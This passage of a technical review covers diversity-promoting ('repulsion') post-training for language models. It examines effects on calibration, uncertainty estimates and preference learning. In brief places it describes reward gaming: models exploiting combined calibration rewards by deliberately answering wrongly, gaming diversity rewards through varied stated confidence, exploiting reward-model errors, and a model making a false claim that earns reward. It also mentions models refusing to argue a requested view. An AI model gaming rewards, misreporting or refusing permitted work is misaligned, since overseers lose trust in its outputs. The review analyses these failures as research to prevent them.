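Slocum and colleagues first trained a Mistral 7B model on chat preferences and compared SPL with DPO at raised token temperatures. SPL balanced quality and diversity better on all nine combinations of three quality measures and three diversity measures. It also beat DPO with other sampling rules on six of the nine.

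A second set of models attempted math problems, with up to 128 tries at each. On the hardest GSM8K problems, DPO solved 48.8%, DPO at a higher temperature solved 54.1%, and SPL solved 58.3%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a competition set, the scores in the same order were 28.0%, 30.6% and 31.9%. With min-p sampling, which drops very unlikely tokens, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on MATH, so part of SPL's advantage depends on the sampling rule.

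They then measured calibration on MMLU and TruthfulQA, using the probabilities of the answer letters A to D. The DPO model had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the model it started from. As the global temperature rose, SPL's ECE fell below that of the starting model, while accuracy stayed similar.

This is good evidence that flattening an overconfident model's probabilities can improve its calibration. But when the answer is a single letter, global temperature and token temperature have the same effect on the target, so raising the DPO model's sampling temperature should bring much the same benefit. The test also doesn't show that a model that writes more varied stories gives better probabilities for facts.

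### The same shift can help or harm

Suppose a model gives two incompatible claims probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06, and the reward is the same for both. The similarity penalty worked out earlier changes these to 0.72 and 0.28. If the model was calibrated, the more likely claim is true 94% of the time, and the model now gives it 22 percentage points too little probability. The chance that a single sampled answer is right falls from 89% to 69%. A majority vote over many samples would still pick the more likely claim, so a test based on majority votes could miss the loss of calibration.

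If the likelier claim were true only 72% of the time, and post-training had raised its probability from 0.72 to 0.94, the same penalty would restore calibration exactly. The calculation is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on which claim is true.

Repulsion can therefore help when training has removed justified uncertainty and the penalty happens to have the right strength. No single strength can suit every question. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models reasoning step by step were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on harder mathematics. A single penalty would push confidence in the same direction on both, although they need opposite corrections.

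The similarity measure adds another error. If an embedding gives the two claims a similarity of 0.9, perhaps because they are the same sentence with a different date, the penalty lowers 0.94 only to about 0.915. The model's confidence would then appear higher for dates than for names, even when the evidence for both is equally strong.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proposes rewarding variety only among correct answers. This stops the variety reward from directly promoting false claims. The change doesn't restore calibration, because a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one still favours putting all the probability on the most likely answer.

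SetPO may have the more useful side effect of lowering the model's confidence on questions it tends to fail, because its small credit encourages different answers when every answer in a group is wrong. This still needs to be tested.

### A repulsion term that does calibrate

One form of repulsion has calibrated answers as its optimum. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, there is no KL penalty, and the kernel checks only whether two final answers match. Let dₖ be the chance that answer k is correct, given what the model can learn from the question, and let pₖ be the probability the model gives it. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the objective is

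Σ pₖdₖ − ½ Σ pₖ² = ½ Σ dₖ² − ½ Σ (pₖ − dₖ)²

The model can't change the first sum on the right. The second sum is smallest when every pₖ equals dₖ, so a model whose evidence supports probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06 would keep them.

*SanSi* (2026) derives the same result for a model that chooses among fixed options. It subtracts the model's probability for each answer from that answer's reward and shows that training then follows the Brier score. In three runs, the ECE was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary supervised training. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

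Calibration requires exactly the right weight. If two claims have chances of 0.75 and 0.25, a weight of 4 gives probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44, while a weight of 0.2 makes the model give the likelier claim every time. Ordinary GRPO with groups of eight would reduce a weight of 1 to about 0.43, which is also low enough for the model to always give the likelier claim. A cosine similarity of 0.7 between the two claims would have the same effect. A developer who wants calibration from repulsion therefore needs an exact check of the final answer and a corrected weight. Using the Brier score itself would be simpler.

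### Estimating uncertainty from varied answers

Some systems use variety among a model's answers as a warning sign. To compute semantic entropy, a system samples several answers to a question, groups those that imply one another, and calculates −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers. The result is 0 if ten answers all make the same claim and 0.50 if they split eight to two. A high value suggests that the model's answers are unreliable.

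Kernel language entropy replaces the strict groups with a table of similarities, so two partly overlapping answers count as partly different. When both are computed from the same table, it equals the logarithm of the Vendi score. So one formula can measure both variety, which a developer may want to increase, and uncertainty, which a user wants reported accurately.

Output collapse already interferes with these estimates. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions. All ten fell into one group on 40% of the questions when answers were grouped by shared words, and on 79% when they were grouped by embeddings. The entropy on those questions is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. The share of such questions also depended on the training recipe. With word-based grouping, it was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the aligned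 version, but only 0.5% for an aligned Tulu 3 model.

On 200 TruthfulQA questions, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. TruthfulQA is especially hard for this measure because a model may repeat the same misconception every time.

Repulsion would make fewer of these entropies zero, but it could also put questions in the wrong order. Suppose that before training, a model gives the likelier claim 0.94 on one question and 0.90 on another, and both figures are calibrated. The two claims in the first question look unrelated to the embedding, and those in the second have a similarity of 0.9. The same penalty as before has these effects:

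| Question | Probability before | Entropy before | Probability after | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated claims | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Similar claims | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.39 |

After training, the question with stronger evidence appears to be the more uncertain one. Rescaling the entropies can't correct this, because any rule that treats higher entropy as greater uncertainty leaves the questions in the wrong order.

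Repulsion that changes only the wording should do less harm to semantic entropy, which groups paraphrases together, though it could still raise an entropy computed from embeddings. Two possible precautions are to estimate uncertainty by sampling from the model as it was before repulsion, or to use a measure that needs only one answer. One such measure, the uncertainty over individual tokens, ranked right and wrong answers correctly about 60% of the time on the questions where all ten answers agreed. Liu leaves tests of diversity-preserving training, including SPL, to future work.

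### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can instead state its confidence in words or numbers, but it does this badly without special training. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the chat template to ask post-trained models how likely each multiple-choice option was to be correct, the ECE of the stated percentages ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

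A proper scoring rule rewards honest confidence, because a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies such rules to reinforcement learning. With the Brier score, a model that gives an answer and states a confidence q earns

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the best choice is q = p, which earns p² on average, so answers that are more likely to be right earn more. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over users who tolerate different levels of risk.

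The logarithmic score is also proper, but adding it to a reward for correctness can encourage wrong answers. Suppose a model receives 1 for a right answer plus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. With an honest confidence of 50%, it receives 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could receive 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which is the better strategy whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this incentive as the reason for choosing the bounded Brier score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models exploit some combined rewards on practical datasets.

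*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trains models to state their uncertainty, using a reward based on entropy rather than on right-or-wrong outcomes alone. If the entropy came from a model trained with repulsion, the stated uncertainty could contain the errors described above.

A developer can reward stated confidence on factual questions and variety in stories. If both rewards apply to the same response, the similarity measure should ignore the stated confidence. Otherwise the model could earn a diversity reward by stating 60% confidence in one answer and 90% in the next.

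*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spreads out the confidence values that models state, because models tend to fall back on a few, such as 0.8 and 0.9. One reward favours underused ranges of confidence, and another favours distinct values. The aim is to rank answers more finely by reliability. This works only if answers with higher stated confidence are more often right, so these rewards need to be combined with one for correctness.

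### Repulsion studies that measured calibration

*Geometry-Aware Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning on the Stiefel Manifold* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It trains four adapters for Llama 2 7B with a version of SVGD and averages their predictions on multiple-choice questions. Each adapter is a product of three small matrices, and the method keeps the columns of the outer two perpendicular. The table compares this method's ECE with that of a single adapter and of independently trained adapters of the same design.

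| Test | One adapter | Independent adapters | SVGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small training set | 27.3% | 24.1% | 17.7% |
| WinoGrande, medium training set | 19.8% | 15.1% | 11.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 28.3% | 26.5% | 17.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 11.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 13.5% | 12.6% | 9.2% |
| BoolQ | 5.1% | 4.6% | 4.2% |

Accuracy was about the same as with independent adapters. ECE was also lower on four tests that differed from the training data, although by only about one percentage point on chemistry and physics. Ordinary SVGD on standard adapters had a lower ECE than independent standard adapters on the first six tests, but a higher ECE on three of the other four.

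The study compares complete methods, so it can't show how much of the gain came from repulsion. SVGD also shares gradients between the adapters, which might reduce overfitting by itself. On the small WinoGrande set, accuracy kept rising as Tran and colleagues added adapters, but ECE began to rise at six adapters. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) similarly found that larger ensembles could become underconfident on easy data while improving on hard data.

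BLoB, a method without repulsion, had the lowest ECE on most of the tests. On the small WinoGrande set, its ECE was 2.7%, but it answered only 53% of the two-option questions correctly, little better than guessing.

These adapters learned from correct answers with an ordinary prediction loss, which already favours calibrated probabilities. The result is therefore weak evidence about how adding repulsion to reinforcement learning would affect calibration. Dia claims to produce "uncertainty-aware" policies from repelling experts but reports no calibration measure. The main results for DARLING, DQO and SetPO concern quality, accuracy and variety rather than calibration.

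A direct test would train one model with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with the same rewards plus repulsion. Each model would answer each factual question 50 times, and its confidence would be the share of samples in the largest group of matching answers. The test should report ECE and the Brier score, and whether confidence is too high or too low on easy and hard questions separately. It should also include the ordinary model at a sampling temperature chosen on a separate set of questions. If that model is as well calibrated as the one trained with repulsion, a developer who cares only about calibration has no reason to add the repulsion term.

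## Using varied answers to learn what overseers prefer

A repulsion term that harms a finished model's calibration may still be useful earlier, while overseers are comparing answers. If the language model has collapsed, the two answers in each comparison are nearly the same, so the reward model learns almost nothing from the overseer's choice. It can learn more from varied answers, but only if they differ in ways it has not yet learned to score.

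### What one comparison teaches

Suppose the reward model scores an answer y as r(y) = w · φ(y). Here φ(y) is a list of features, such as an embedding, and w holds the weights that the model has to learn. Let Δ be the difference between two answers' features. The usual preference formula for reward models, known as the Bradley-Terry model, then puts the chance that an overseer prefers the first answer at

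p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·Δ))

Let c be 1 if the overseer picks the first answer and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the choice then changes with w at the rate (c − p)Δ. The average square of this rate is the Fisher information, which measures how much a comparison narrows the range of plausible weights. The average of (c − p)² is p(1 − p), so for a single feature

information = p(1 − p) Δ²

At p = 0.5, a comparison with a feature difference of 0.1 provides 0.0025 units of information, and one with a difference of 1 provides 0.25, a hundred times as much. The standard error of the estimated weight is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 400 comparisons with the larger difference or 40,000 with the smaller one.

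*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each kind, using a prompt that asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. An overseer's choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." shows at most which phrasing they prefer, while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral." shows which reading of the comment is right.

Uncertainty sampling, a common rule for choosing comparisons, can also favor near-copies by mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the rule as picking the pairs whose winner the reward model is least sure of. Two near-identical answers always have a predicted p close to 0.5, so they score highly under a rule that accounts for p(1 − p) but ignores Δ².

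### Variety that teaches nothing

Two very different answers can still make a poor comparison if one is obviously better. If w is 5 and Δ is 1, the better answer wins 99.3% of the time and the information is only 0.0066, little more than for the near-copies.

The answers may also differ in a way that overseers have already judged many times. With several features, information adds up to a matrix M. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) connects the choice of comparisons to classical experimental design, where one standard goal is to make the determinant of M large. A new comparison raises the logarithm of this determinant by

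ln(1 + p(1 − p) · Δᵀ M⁻¹ Δ)

Suppose the features are a story's tone and its plot, and the reward model starts with an information of 1 about each. After 40 comparisons of stories that differ by 1 in tone only, at p = 0.5, the information about tone is 11. Another such comparison adds 0.02 to the log determinant, while a first comparison of stories that differ by 1 in plot only adds 0.22. DQO also uses a determinant, but it depends only on the answers in the current group, so DQO would reward a difference in tone as much after those 40 comparisons as before them.

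A developer who has only a collapsed model can also pair answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, if scores follow a bell curve, such pairs differ more in reward on average than pairs of answers to the same prompt, and overseers label them more accurately. But these pairs can't show whether overseers would have preferred a different story in reply to the same prompt.

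### Asking where the reward model is unsure

Instead of using repulsion, developers can train several reward models and ask overseers about the answers that the models score differently. *RewardUQ* (2026) lists a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues among the work that selects comparisons by uncertainty. In that paper, people compared pairs of short clips of simulated robots and video games, and the program chose the pairs for which an ensemble of reward predictors gave the most different predictions.

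In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues tested four ways of choosing a pair of answers. In all but the first, Google's small Gemini Nano model generated 100 candidate answers to each prompt. In the last two, the reward model had ten small output networks, or heads, each giving its own score.

| Method | How it chooses two answers |
|---|---|
| Passive | Samples both from the language model |
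| Boltzmann | Favours candidates with high predicted reward |
| Infomax | Takes the pair whose predicted winner varies most between heads |
| Double Thompson sampling | Draws two heads at random and takes each one's favourite |

Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 comparisons to reach the quality that passive sampling reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well early but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept refining its estimates of answers already known to be poor.

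Both uncertainty-based methods fail if all ten heads agree, so the heads need to differ. Dwaracherla and colleagues kept them different by pulling each one toward its own random starting weights. A repulsion term between heads might also work, and it would act on small networks instead of whole language models.

The language model stayed fixed in the 2024 experiments, but Asghari and colleagues updated a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the program sampled 16 answers and chose the pair whose predicted winner varied most across 100 heads. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the model matched one trained on 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers. Fitted curves suggest a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but that extrapolates far beyond the data.

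Uncertainty explains only part of the tenfold saving. Frequent updates alone also beat the fixed data set, and the training rule included a small constant that kept performance from falling late in training. Both studies used a larger reward model in place of the overseers and also used it to score the results. The 2026 study tested its models by always taking the most probable next token, so it shows that varied answers can help during training but not that the finished model's answers vary.

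### When the selection rules fail

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that some of these methods can do worse than choosing pairs at random. They took answers from 30 open models and had a judge model label the chosen pairs. They then used the labels to train one model with DPO and a separate reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model. Differences below 0.008 in the first score column and 0.02 in the second may be noise.

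| How the pair was chosen | DPO model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always the same small and large Qwen model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling often paired two strong answers, so the labels contained little contrast. Near-ties are also far from the most informative comparisons under the information formula. For a given weight on a single feature, p(1 − p)Δ² is largest when the better answer wins about 92% of the time. The same method may have succeeded for Dwaracherla and colleagues because they used their reward model to pick the best of 100 answers from one language model, where fine distinctions between good answers matter more.

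The last row is the clearest sign that variety matters. Always comparing the same two Qwen models gave enough contrast for DPO but produced by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the reward model's poor performance to a lack of diversity and leave explicit diversity constraints to future work.

Newer research mostly improves the uncertainty estimates or the guarantees. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) notes that computing exact uncertainty about rewards is intractable for nearly all reward models of this size. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) track reward uncertainty by updating an estimate after each comparison, but they tested the method on control tasks, not language. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a bound on the number of labels that adapts to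 the problem's difficulty.

### Optimism about untried answers

Choosing among sampled answers doesn't help if the language model almost never writes the good one. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, address this with XPO, which changes the language model's own training:

1. Sample one answer from the current model and one from the reference model, and have an overseer choose between them.
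2. Add the choice to the data and compute the ordinary DPO loss.
3. Add α times the total log-probability that the model gives to the reference model's sampled answers, and minimize the sum.

The third step lowers the probability of answers that the reference model already gives, so other answers become more likely. The overseers' choices then train the model away from any of these new answers that turn out to be bad. XPO therefore resembles repulsion from the reference model, although it has no explicit similarity measure.

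Xie and colleagues prove that ordinary online DPO, which samples both answers from the current model, can fail even with only two possible answers. If the reference model rarely gives the better one, training can stay well short of the optimum for ½ · e^(1/(8β)) comparisons, which is about 134,000 for a KL penalty weight β of 0.01 and 36 billion for 0.005. XPO's bound on the number of comparisons avoids this exponential dependence on β, but it grows exponentially with the range of the rewards and assumes that training solves a difficult optimization problem exactly. In a preliminary experiment, XPO needed significantly less preference data than other versions of DPO. Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier exploration methods, including XPO, reduce the data needed by a factor of two to five.

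### Choosing pairs for their diversity

The closest test of repulsion for this purpose comes from Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. They sampled up to 128 answers to each prompt and sent overseers only the pair with the highest

a(y) + a(y′) − λ · s(y, y′)

Here a(y) is an answer's average similarity to the whole pool, a rough measure of quality, and s(y, y′) is the cosine similarity between the two chosen answers. The last part is a repulsion term that affects which questions are chosen but does not change the language model's training objective.

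On the AlpacaFarm instructions, a model trained with DPO on random pairs beat its starting point 57.1% of the time. With λ = 0, which picks the two most typical answers, the win rate fell to 55.3%. With λ = 0.5 it rose to 60.3%, and quadrupling λ changed the result little. On prompts that test harmlessness, diverse pairs raised the win rate from 68.3% to 71.6%. On helpfulness prompts, the win rate rose 0.6 points under one judge model and fell 1.2 points under another.

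The drop at λ = 0 matches what the information formula predicts for near-copies. But Jinnai and Honda took their labels from an existing reward model and didn't train a new one, so the test doesn't directly measure what a new reward model would learn from diverse pairs. DivPO also uses diversity to build its pairs, but Lanchantin and colleagues score the answers with an existing reward model and collect no new judgments.

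*Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) uses diversity more selectively. It takes 20 answers with nearly the same score from a general reward model, sorts them into four clusters by embedding, and has GPT-4 compare one answer from each cluster. Because the answers already match in general quality, the comparisons can reveal personal taste, and this is a sensible place to use repulsion.

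### One reward for people who disagree

Better questions don't help if people want different things and the reward model averages over them. Suppose 55% of overseers prefer answer A to answer B, and a reward model learns this exactly. The reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If the reference model finds the two equally likely, the target distribution's odds in favour of A are

(0.55 / 0.45)^(1/β)

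With β = 0.1, the target gives A 88% of the time. With β = 0.01, the odds are about 500 million to 1 in favor of A. More labels make the estimate of the gap more precise but don't change this result. The survey on income inequality showed the same effect with four options.

Methods that need fewer labels therefore reach the majority's answer sooner. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulation, two labels for the same pair agreed only 62% of the time on average, as they would if overseers typically split about three to one. The researchers treat the labels as coming from a pool of different people, and their reward model learns the pool's average.

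Disagreement between people also differs from uncertainty about what they prefer. More labels reduce the disagreement between heads, but a pair on which people split evenly stays at p = 0.5. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) trains reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each answer, partly to detect pairs on which annotators would disagree. A developer could use such a model to find prompts where a single averaged reward is misleading.

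### Losing the ability to take another side

A one-sided default would matter less if users could ask for another view and get it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested whether models keep the ability to give another view when asked. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model toward each side. They used imitation on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

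They then measured, on new questions, which side the model took by default, whether it followed an instruction to take either side, and whether it could identify which answer matched a described view.

During imitation training, the models came to choose the trained side on nearly all questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Their ability to take the other side on request, which Dierking and colleagues call steerability, was high at first and fell as training continued. It fell further when DPO or RLHF used a weaker KL penalty. Both effects carried over to topics left out of training. Steerability declined later when the models wrote freely than when they chose an option, so some could still argue for a view they no longer selected.

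When models failed to follow an instruction, they usually also failed to recognize the matching answer. Less often, they recognized the answer but refused to give it. When Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the Llama models on recognition questions alone, both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models largely kept their defaults. The recognition and steering prompts were similarly worded, which may explain part of the improvement.

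Except in some RLHF runs, the training data treated one side as unanimously preferred, which created stronger pressure than a slim majority would. Losing the ability to argue the other side still matters for preference learning, because asking a model to do so is an easy way to produce a varied pair of answers. If the model can't, overseers who hold that view may never see it argued.

### Views people hold, or merely different ones?

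A similarity penalty can bring back a minority view, but it doesn't account for how many people hold that view. If two unrelated views get their rewards from a majority vote and the KL penalty is very weak, the difference between their probabilities is the reward gap divided by the similarity penalty's weight λ. With λ = 2, a 55–45 split stays almost exactly the same and a 70–30 split becomes 71–29, but a 90–10 split becomes 100–0, which eliminates the minority view.

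The penalty can also give probability to views that nobody holds. Suppose a third answer, unrelated to the other two, loses to B 62% of the time. Overseers may tolerate it even if none of them agree with it. In the 55–45 case, it would get 14% of the probability, and A and B would fall to 48% and 38%.

MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* that trains one model to answer under six numbered roles, has a similar limit. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on top book lists, the original Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The six roles named *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Night Tiger*, *The Midnight Library* and *The Great Gatsby*. Four of these titles contain "night", and *The Night Fire*, a crime novel, is an unlikely answer to the question.

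The roles add diversity beyond what prompting alone provides. Training raised the average embedding distance 77% above that of an untrained model prompted with the role numbers, and training with a single role gave smaller gains.

With reasoning turned on, the distance between answers to the same open-ended query rose from 0.14 to 0.91. Their average cosine similarity was then about 0.09, roughly what Jiang and colleagues found for answers to unrelated queries, though the embedding models may differ. The quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.9 to 3.4, and some of the roles had probably strayed from the question. With reasoning turned off, quality on NoveltyBench rose, but answers hardly became more varied on a task of proposing new research papers.

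The role numbers don't correspond to groups of people, and the main experiments don't compare the roles' answers with people's opinions. The roles could supply varied pairs of answers for overseers to judge, but researchers would still need a survey to learn which views are common.

Dierking and colleagues propose specifying the shares directly. Their method, stance-distribution matching, adds a penalty for departing from a chosen distribution over perspectives. As the KL penalty becomes very weak, the share of perspective s approaches a value proportional to

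q(s) · e^(M(s)/ω)

where q(s) is the chosen share, M(s) is the highest reward available within that perspective, and ω is the penalty's weight. With chosen shares of 55% and 45%, a reward gap of 0.2 and ω = 1, the majority view ends at 60% instead of near certainty. Among answers that express the same view, the relative probabilities stay as ordinary RLHF would set them.

In two preliminary tests, the method moved a model's answers on one value closer to the chosen shares while a reward pushed its answers on another value to one side. The method relies on a judge model to recognize each stance, and someone has to choose the shares. When a survey can supply the shares, this method is a more direct remedy than repulsion.

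### Flaws in the reward model

Wider exploration also leads the language model to answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. In the example with tone and plot, 40 comparisons reduce the standard error of the tone weight to 0.30, but the standard error of the plot weight is still 1. Suppose a language model tries 100 equally good stories with unusual plots, and the reward model's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring story is then overrated by about 2.5 on average, and training reinforces it because of that error.

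A quality gate doesn't prevent this if the same reward model decides which answers pass. A similarity penalty can make it worse by sending the language model further from familiar answers.

But an overseer who sees the overrated story can correct its score. Without exploration, the error would stay hidden until a user's request or later training exposed it. *RewardUQ* describes how developers can use the same uncertainty estimate both to choose which answers to label and to discourage the language model from seeking uncertain rewards. A cautious developer would do both, showing unusual answers to overseers first and reinforcing them only after the uncertainty has fallen.

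Whether exploration helps or harms depends first on when new labels arrive. If the reward model is frozen, it gets no new labels, and more exploration only gives training more errors to exploit. But Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse even with frequent new labels. Their small constant prevented the decline, but they did not establish what caused the decline, so exploitation of the reward model is only one possible explanation.

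Overseers must also be able to notice the flaw. The DARLING model that claimed to use a cryptographic random number generator would keep its reward if overseers believed the claim. New labels would then reinforce the reward model's mistake.

The choice of which pairs to label also matters. Once training has exploited a flaw, every answer the model gives may share it. Two such answers do not differ in the flawed feature, so Δ is zero. Comparing them gives no information about that feature, however many labels the developer collects. XPO avoids this by always comparing a new answer with one from the reference model. Repulsion could also help if it produces some answers without the flaw.

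A direct test would train four models, covering each combination of training with or without repulsion and using a reward model that is either frozen or updated on new labels every few hundred steps. The two runs with new labels should use the same number of them. People who supplied none of the labels would rate the final answers, and the developer would compare their ratings with the reward model's scores. If repulsion widens the gap between ratings and scores when the reward model is frozen but narrows it when the reward model is updated, then the varied answers are exposing the reward model's flaws faster than training can exploit them.
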